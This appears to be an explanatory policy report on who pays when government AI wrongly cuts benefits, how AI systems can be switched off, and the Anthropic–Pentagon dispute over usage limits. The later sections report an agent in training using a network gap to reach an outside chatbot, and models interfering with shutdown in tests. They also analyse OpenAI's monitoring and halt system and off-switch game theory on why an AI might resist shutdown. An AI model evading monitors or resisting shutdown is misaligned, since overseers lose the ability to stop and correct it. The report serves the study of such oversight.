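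Officials in Arkansas lost their claim to qualified immunity in a lawsuit over cuts to home care. In 2019 the state began using a new algorithm to decide who qualified. It found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal. This broke a clear rule. The district court noted in *Elder v. Putnam* that the state may not end or reduce benefits before the hearing if the claimant appeals in time. The claimants' lawyers say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that they warned the state more than 20 times before suing the officials individually. The state settled for almost $500,000 and promised better notices and appeals.

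The settlement probably resulted more from the clear rule and the ignored warnings than from any fault in the algorithm. The state, rather than the officials, paid it. US governments often pay when their employees are sued over their work, which helps claimants but gives the employees less to fear from a lawsuit.

Some other countries, including Britain and Australia, allow claims for misfeasance in public office, which the Robodebt claimants alleged. But these claims require knowledge or recklessness, so they would fail against an official who sincerely trusted the software.

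### Orders to fix the system

Even if a court cannot award the woman money for her house, it may still be able to stop the agency from treating other people the same way. One example is *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the state's formula for setting care budgets. The judge found the formula so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. Officials had started with 3,512 records, but their software could use only 733. They estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished human reconsideration of the budgets, reviewers had increased 62% of those they looked at.

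The judge also found the appeals process inadequate, because many of these claimants could not manage an appeal alone and nearly 39% had no legal guardian. He ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly. The state also had to write clear standards for appeals and find each claimant a competent representative before confirming a cut.

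The claimants did get money, because an earlier order had blocked the cuts while the case continued. Extending that order to everyone in the programme would restore more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. But although the state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system, ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state had still not introduced a fair one when the court appointed a special master, an outside supervisor, in 2024.

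Secrecy was the decisive problem in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Houston's schools rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The software company SAS kept the calculations secret even from the school district, which never checked them. The judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He rejected their argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

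The teachers had not asked for damages. To settle the case, the district paid $237,000 in legal costs and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. On this reasoning, the disabled woman would have a stronger case if the agency could not tell her how the AI reached its recommendation than if the AI were just inaccurate.

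### When the official would have decided the same way

The agency may argue that the AI did not cause the loss because the official would have ended the payment anyway. A similar argument succeeded at the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score and because the company behind the software kept its method secret. COMPAS's developer has said he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

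The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The higher court found no violation of due process, because other factors supported the sentence and the score had not determined it. Loomis received no new sentencing hearing. The court did set limits for future cases, including a rule that a score must not be the deciding factor in judging whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community.

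Houston's school district also argued that its scores were only one factor, but the judge did not believe this. The district had set a goal of removing at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. The disabled woman might look for similar targets at her agency.

### British rulings on face recognition

British courts have tested police face recognition mainly by examining the rules that govern it. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), Edward Bridges, a campaigner who had twice been near police cameras in Cardiff, won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal. The police had no clear rules on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. Their data protection assessment wrongly assumed that they were not infringing the right to private life. They had also failed to take reasonable steps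 to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

Bridges received declarations that the police had acted unlawfully. The Court of Appeal made no order on costs because the parties had agreed to pay their own. The judges thought the use of the cameras was proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

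In April 2026 the High Court of Justice dismissed a challenge to the London police's facial recognition policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. In February 2024 the force's software had matched Shaun Thompson with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Unlike the rules in *Bridges*, the force's policy specified who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras, and it required senior officers to authorise each use.

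The police adopted that policy seven months after stopping Thompson, so the ruling did not decide whether his stop was lawful. A lawful policy can still produce a wrong match, and a person harmed by that match would need a separate claim about what happened to them. The claimants also did not argue that the police had breached their legal duty to consider equality, one of the grounds on which Bridges had won.

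### Why product liability may not cover lost benefits

The AI's supplier did not decide to end the payment and has no contract with the woman. She could sue it for negligence, but courts in the United States and England are reluctant to make companies pay strangers for purely financial losses. A US supplier may also argue that it built what the government ordered. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of defence for military equipment in 1988, and some courts have applied it to other goods.

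Product liability looks more promising because it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and AI. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while earlier products generally remain under the 1985 rules. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

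The directive does not cover the kinds of harm the woman suffered. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. Her missing payments fit none of these categories, and losing her home to the lender does not count as damage to property because the house itself was not damaged. The directive's preamble says that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it.

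She might have a claim for diagnosed depression if losing her home caused it. She would still have to persuade a court that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that its recommendation, rather than the official's approval, caused her illness.

A second EU proposal would have helped more with financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It would have applied to any type of loss that a country's negligence law already covered, but would not have required the country to compensate other losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

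### Contracts between the agency and the supplier

If the agency has to pay, its contract with the supplier may determine how much it can recover. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppliers commonly limit these promises, for example by capping them at a year's fees or excluding indirect losses.

Suppose the agency pays $200,000 a year for the AI and the contract caps the supplier's liability at that amount. A fault in the model leads officials to end 50 valid claims, and a court orders the agency to pay each claimant $56,000. The agency owes $2.8 million and can recover only about 7% of it from the supplier. A higher cap would give the supplier a stronger reason to test its model, but the supplier would probably charge more. Some suppliers want the agency to indemnify them instead. US federal agencies generally cannot promise unlimited indemnity,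 because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

Contracts can also make mistakes harder to correct. Houston's school district told teachers that recalculating one score would mean paying for the entire analysis again, and might change every other teacher's score. In Idaho, the publisher of an assessment tool the state was considering did not let Medicaid recipients see its manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a judge ruled that withholding it throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The state had to get the manual released or choose another tool. An agency should check for terms like these before signing, because a supplier's secrecy does not excuse a constitutional violation.

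### Three ways to assign liability

Legislatures could change these rules so that the agency pays for every wrongful decision, pays only if it was at fault, or shares liability with the supplier.

| Rule | Compensation | Deterrence | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays regardless of fault | Claimant proves only the wrongful decision and her loss | Strong if the money comes from the agency's own budget | Makes every error expensive, including unavoidable ones |
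| Agency pays if at fault | Claimant needs the agency's records and often an expert | Rewards careful testing, if claimants can prove carelessness | Protects careful agencies, which may adopt more readily |
| Agency and supplier share | Claimant can recover from either | Also reaches the company able to fix the model | Raises prices and may discourage small suppliers |

Suppose better testing would cost the agency $300,000 and prevent 20 wrongful decisions, each causing $56,000 of loss beyond the back payments owed. The testing would save claimants $1.12 million, but an agency that owes only back payments would gain almost nothing from it. If the agency had to pay for those losses regardless of fault, testing would save it $820,000 after the cost of the testing.

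A fault-based rule could have the same effect, but only if claimants can afford to prove their cases. The Idaho court awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for about four years of work, roughly seven times the $56,000 the disabled woman lost beyond her benefits. That was reasonable for a case covering thousands of people, but nobody would spend that much to recover her loss alone. She would need a group claim, or a rule requiring the agency to prove it had been careful.

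Compensating people regardless of fault also has problems. In the United States, a central fund pays most court judgments against federal agencies, so the agency responsible may hardly notice the cost. If the agency pays from its own budget instead, other claimants may get worse service.

The rule could also discourage improvements if it covered only AI errors. Suppose officials working alone wrongly end 6 of every 100 claims they review, and AI reduces this to 4. An agency that must compensate only the victims of AI errors would save money by keeping the worse process. Applying the rule to every wrongful decision, with or without AI, would be fairer but would cost more. A legislature could limit compensation to serious losses, such as the loss of a home.

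Sharing liability makes sense when both sides contributed to the harm. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability for suppliers' AI as well as for agencies' own. But if the woman had to work out each side's share herself, she could wait years while the agency blamed the model and the supplier blamed the data. The agency could pay her first and then recover the supplier's share. It chose the system and has the records, so it is much better placed than she is to argue about why the AI overlooked her medical report.

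## What does it take to switch a system off?

If a faulty model leads officials to end 50 valid disability claims, and each claimant loses $56,000 beyond the missed payments, switching the model off after the fifth claim would prevent about $2.5 million of those losses. But switching a system off can mean anything from hiding a score on a caseworker's screen to cutting the power to a building.

### From the power supply to the caseworker's screen

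Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe several levels at which someone could stop an AI system. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with the technical control to stop the system at that level. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. The table applies this to a benefits agency that rents a scoring model running in a commercial data centre.

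| Level | Who would usually control it | What else might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | The data-centre operator; the electricity company controls only the grid supply | Everything running on the same chips or supply |
| Data centre | The cloud company | Other customers' services, and perhaps the agency's own payment system |
| Network | The agency's network staff or its internet provider | Anything that uses the same connection, such as the claims database |
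| Model access | The supplier, which issues the accounts | Every tool that relies on the account, or every customer if the supplier withdraws the model |
| Software around the model | The agency, or the contractor that maintains its case-management software | Often only the scores |

An intervention can be narrow or broad at any level. Network staff can block one internet address or thousands, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

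Operators do not always know what else depends on their equipment, so deliberately shutting it down could unexpectedly disrupt other services. In July 2025, OpenAI's engineers made a faulty change to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some services for customers, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had problems for about 35.

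Cutting off model access can affect even more people. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days after the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026. A benefits agency whose scoring tool ran on one of those models would have lost the tool through no fault of its own. A customer can also end its own access, as when the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic's Claude.

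Measures at the lowest levels are meant for more dangerous systems, and cutting the power to stop a fraud model from counting a job twice would be far out of proportion. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches, limits on the connections between chips, and ways to infer from outside measurements what a data centre is computing. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware they can identify, but warn that officials might struggle to locate an escaped AI agent.

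Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticizes lawmakers for wanting AI kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest working out where the problem comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked. For the double-counted job, the problem comes from the data feed. The agency's software contractor could hide the scores and block any suspension based on them, then run a test claim to check that both changes worked. Before anything goes wrong, the agency needs to know how to reach that contractor.

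### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company contains and monitors its models from training to public release. Its measures include a central system called Control Room, which can halt a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI cuts off a training job's access to model output. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, OpenAI's servers check whether it still has permission and, if it doesn't, refuse the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store the results of earlier permission checks.

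This works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program included no way to stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output also stops if Control Room goes down, so a job cannot escape the check by disabling it.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. On September 20, 2026, before OpenAI described this system publicly, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it ended (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Most of the delay came after the review began. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported the delay at the time.

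Halting by default can shorten that part. If OpenAI's staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Control Room is good evidence that a company can build a fast, central stop for its own research, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a government service could stop. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's customer services run on a different, more centralised architecture with its own takedown procedures, so the 35-second figure does not apply to them. A benefits agency may also run its model on its own computers, which no AI company's halt system can control. Blocking further output also does not restore a payment that a caseworker has already suspended using the model's score.

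Research is also easier to interrupt than government services. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. A benefits agency that stopped all its work for 11 days could leave thousands of families without rent money.

### Stopping a benefits model in mid-operation

Suppose the fraud model from the audit example scores 10,000 claims a month, each worth $1,000. It flags 575 of them, including 495 from honest claimants. A caseworker notices that many of the flagged claimants seem to hold two jobs.

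She needs somewhere to report this, and someone has to compare a sample of recent flags with payslips. That check should also establish when the errors began, which may be the day the data feed changed format. The agency will need that date to find everyone affected.

M-25-21 does not say who must order a non-compliant system to stop, so a US agency should name an official and a deputy in advance. The official may hesitate because the evidence is incomplete and a shutdown would embarrass the programme, so the agency could adopt a default like OpenAI's, under which new suspensions stop at the end of the next working day unless someone has shown that the flags are sound.

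Cutting access usually means changing the case-management software so that it no longer displays scores or acts on them. Staff should also look for scores held elsewhere. For example, an overnight run may have already scored tomorrow's claims, or a housing office may receive the same scores. Staff should not delete the model, its settings or its logs, because auditors and tribunals will need them as evidence.

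After a system is switched off, the agency will still be acting on its earlier scores. Some suspensions will be due to take effect the next day, some letters will be at the printer, and debt collectors may already have other cases. The agency should put all of these on hold and keep paying people. If staff are told to "freeze affected cases", they might stop the payments too.

### Why a stop needs a fallback

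If the agency's software releases a payment only after the model has scored the claim, turning off the model blocks all 10,000 payments. Checking every claim by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,333 hours. Ten officers with 120 hours a month each for this work could check 3,600 claims, leaving 6,400 families waiting. About 6,340 of those families would be honest, nearly 13 times as many as the faulty model wrongly flagged each month.

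The agency could instead pay everyone by default and have the ten officers check claims at random. They would find about 36 of the 100 wrongful claims, compared with the model's 80. Missing another 44 would cost about $44,000 a month, a small amount to pay to avoid delaying more than $6 million owed to honest families. Random checks would also give the agency a better estimate of how much fraud there is.

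Paying by default would be riskier if organised fraudsters learned that the checks were down, so an agency might keep a few simple rules, such as holding a payment when several claims share one bank account. Some services have no safe default. A child welfare hotline that loses its risk score cannot ignore every report or investigate every family, so it needs experienced people who can set priorities without the software.

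An agency that switches off a model may no longer have staff who can do the work. If it bought the model to save labour, it has probably cut those staff, and the ones who remain may not have assessed a claim without the model for years. The agency could test its fallback by working without the model for a day or two each year. This would reduce productivity somewhat, but it would show whether officers still have the access, skills and time to do the job.

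### Repairing the damage and restarting

Switching off the model does not help the people it has already harmed. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 but was still refunding people in 2017.

If the benefits model had been faulty for three months, it would have flagged 1,725 claims in that time. Checking them properly would take 575 hours. That is almost half of the ten officers' time for a month, and they would also be running the fallback. It would be kinder, and probably simpler, to restore all the suspended payments immediately and check the claims afterwards.

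Rerunning the model with a corrected feed would identify claims whose scores fall below the threshold of 80, but it would miss other victims, such as a claimant who withdrew her application after receiving a frightening letter. The agency would have to write to everyone affected, accept late appeals, recall debts from collectors and correct any records it had sent to other agencies. It should also remove the mistaken suspensions from the next model's training data. Otherwise that model could learn to flag similar honest families.

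Soon after the failure, the agency should write down the conditions for restarting the system. It might require the corrected data feed to match a sample of payslips, then run the model for a month with its scores hidden from caseworkers and compare those scores with their decisions. The agency should also decide in advance what share of honest claimants the model may flag. Someone who did not champion the system should approve the restart. If the model is no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, as in Amsterdam, the agency should leave it off.

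### Would an AI let people switch it off?

This procedure assumes that the AI does nothing to prevent shutdown. That assumption is safe for a model that only scores claims, but less safe for an agent that can edit files and send messages. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

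An AI could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. If it is pursuing a fixed goal, being off would usually prevent it from achieving that goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses game theory to work out when a rational machine would leave its off-switch alone.

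The game has a robot and a person. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the person but has incomplete information about what that is. It can act immediately without asking her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person who can switch it off, and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because her decision gives it information it did not have.

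If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it will wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if it estimates that she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

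Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more subtly by assuming that a person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They reach a similar conclusion, that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct. Sometimes an AI should not defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions, especially when it has many to choose from.

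The result depends on the strong assumptions that the robot wants what is best for the person, makes only one decision, and can learn what she wants only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

Later work has questioned other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors "typically not realistic". It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when a person cannot see everything the AI sees, the AI may sometimes do better by bypassing her, even if she is perfectly rational.

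Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If programmers make a mistake in how the AI represents human values, the AI can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command, and people would need the off-switch for exactly that kind of mistake. Critics also describe the problem of "fully updated deference". Once an AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from an order to stop, so on this theory it has no reason to comply.

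The game offers a reason to build AI that is uncertain about its goals, but a government should not rely on that uncertainty for its off-switch. Officials make many mistakes, and an AI that deferred only to people it judged reliable might ignore their orders. A minister also has the authority to stop a system even if she is wrong about its value. It would be safer for the agency to control the AI's permissions from a separate system that the AI cannot alter, so that officials can stop the AI whatever it calculates.

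## Can the supplier limit or withdraw the AI?

An AI supplier can sometimes restrict or stop its system without the government's agreement. In 2026 this possibility led to a legal fight between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over the company's Claude models.

Suppose the benefits agency rents a language model to summarise case files and draft letters. The contract might forbid the agency from letting the model end a claim without an official's approval, but it would not physically prevent the agency from doing so. The supplier would have to discover the breach before it could complain, sue or end the contract.

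The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. It might then refuse a caseworker who asks for a letter accusing a claimant of fraud, even if the accusation is sound and the contract allows the request.

Changes in a new version are harder to notice. The supplier might release a model that writes better but leaves out medical details the previous model would have included. The supplier can also end the service, perhaps because it is bankrupt, wants to retire an old model, objects to the agency's conduct or has to obey its own government.

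### Why it matters where the model runs

An agency can use a model on the supplier's computers, in a separate government cloud that another company runs, or on a network with no outside connection. The supplier usually has the most influence in the first case and the least in the last, though the details depend on the contract.

| Supplier's influence | Supplier's cloud | Government cloud | Isolated network |
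|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Supplier may see breaches and can block the account | Supplier may have to rely on what others tell it | Supplier is unlikely to learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | Apply, and the supplier can add outside filters at any time | Apply, but others control most outside filters | Apply until the agency replaces or retrains the model |
| New versions | Supplier can replace the model on its own schedule | Agency or cloud company can test and approve them first | Nothing changes until the agency installs one |
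| Ending the service | Can take effect at once | Usually needs the cloud company's cooperation | Existing copy keeps working, without updates or support |

Isolation protects the agency from a sudden withdrawal, but it also prevents the supplier from fixing faults quickly, and the agency needs staff who can run the model. Isolation doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so an agency that objects to them needs a different version.

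In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and outside companies to resolve the problem. The military was using Claude Gov, which had fewer safeguards and was meant for national security customers.

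### How the Anthropic dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to US$200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a person deciding to.

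That autumn the department demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

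Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government technology. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

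The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Later that week the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all department systems within 180 days.

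The negotiations had not quite ended. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and told him "we are very close here". Michael had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo supporting the designation.

Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. But three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency should know its dependencies and alternatives before it needs to stop a system. The Defense Department's 180 days are a rough guide to how long a replacement can take. If the benefits agency needed that long but its contract guaranteed only 60 days' notice, it would have to work without the model for four months.

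### Judge Lin found no hidden switch

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because one of the laws sends all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic hands over a model for the department's systems, it cannot access, change or shut down that model, or see what the military asks it. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test and approve before use. The two prohibitions were a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

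The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She set aside the designation. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin did not question the department's freedom to choose another supplier.

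### The appeals court looked at the next version

On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch. The majority thought this missed the point, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas had raised the same concern at the hearing in May, when he suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch and considering that the model was unpredictable, according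 to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which helps explain the opposite results.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
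| Anthropic's control over Claude | None over a deployed model | Training shapes each new version |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government had to give it before acting | Notice afterwards was enough in the circumstances |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The findings about control are compatible because Lin was describing a copy the military already had, while Katsas was mainly concerned with later versions. A department could keep the old copy indefinitely, but it would fall behind anyone using newer models.

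But the majority's argument about new versions applies to every AI company, since any of them can change its next model. It therefore supports testing each version more than it supports excluding one company. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why its tests would fail to catch a hidden bias. The government's better argument was that Anthropic had already refused some uses and might refuse more, which a commander planning an operation has good reason to worry about. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

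The courts also differed in how they interpreted an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection, and that the government had identified no attempt to stop the operation.

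Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Such measures could have included keeping Claude for office work or refusing new versions until they passed more tests. Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives he had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

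### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She thought the 2018 law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

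The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, and held Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that Congress's own records give a different picture of the threats the law was meant to address. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in the outcome, but its worry is reasonable. If openly enforcing a usage limit counts as manipulation, many ordinary software licences could fit the definition. The government would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, which would be hard to show for a supplier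 whose AI drafts benefits letters.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

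For now, Anthropic's victory in San Francisco does not restore its defence work, because the surviving designation still bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems.

### What an "any lawful use" clause would change

Civilian agencies may also get broader rights over the AI they buy. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the US government, proposed a clause letting agencies use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also prohibit a system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA revised the draft in June.

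If the benefits agency had a clause like the March draft, its supplier could no longer forbid it to end claims automatically, provided the law allowed that. The agency could also complain if the model refused a lawful request, but someone would still have to retrain the model or supply another version to change its behavior, and that might weaken a useful safeguard. The right to use a model for any lawful purpose also would not oblige the supplier to keep offering it after the contract ends.

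The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides what the law allows. At first this will usually be the agency and its own lawyers. Australia's government defended its Robodebt scheme for years before conceding that the debts claimed under it had no legal basis. Under an "any lawful use" term, a supplier that doubted the scheme was legal would have had to convince the government or a court that it wasn't before it could safely object.

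Some uses of AI may be lawful only because legislators have not considered them yet, which was part of Amodei's argument about surveillance. The usual remedy is to change the law, but that can take years, and an agency can use the AI in the meantime.

### Should a company be able to say no?

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how the state uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own rules, the limits on police surveillance might depend on which company won the contract. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

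This argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, requiring a phone call for an emergency exception would be a poor arrangement for a military. A company could publish its limits in advance without claiming a say in each decision.

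Suppliers also have good reasons to set limits. They may know better than the customer where a product fails, and a company that thinks its model will misidentify targets should not have to sell it for targeting. A company's staff may also object on moral grounds to work that the law permits. A right to refuse doesn't give the company control of public policy if the government can buy from someone else or build its own system.

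Supporters of the government accept much of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", though he faults Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

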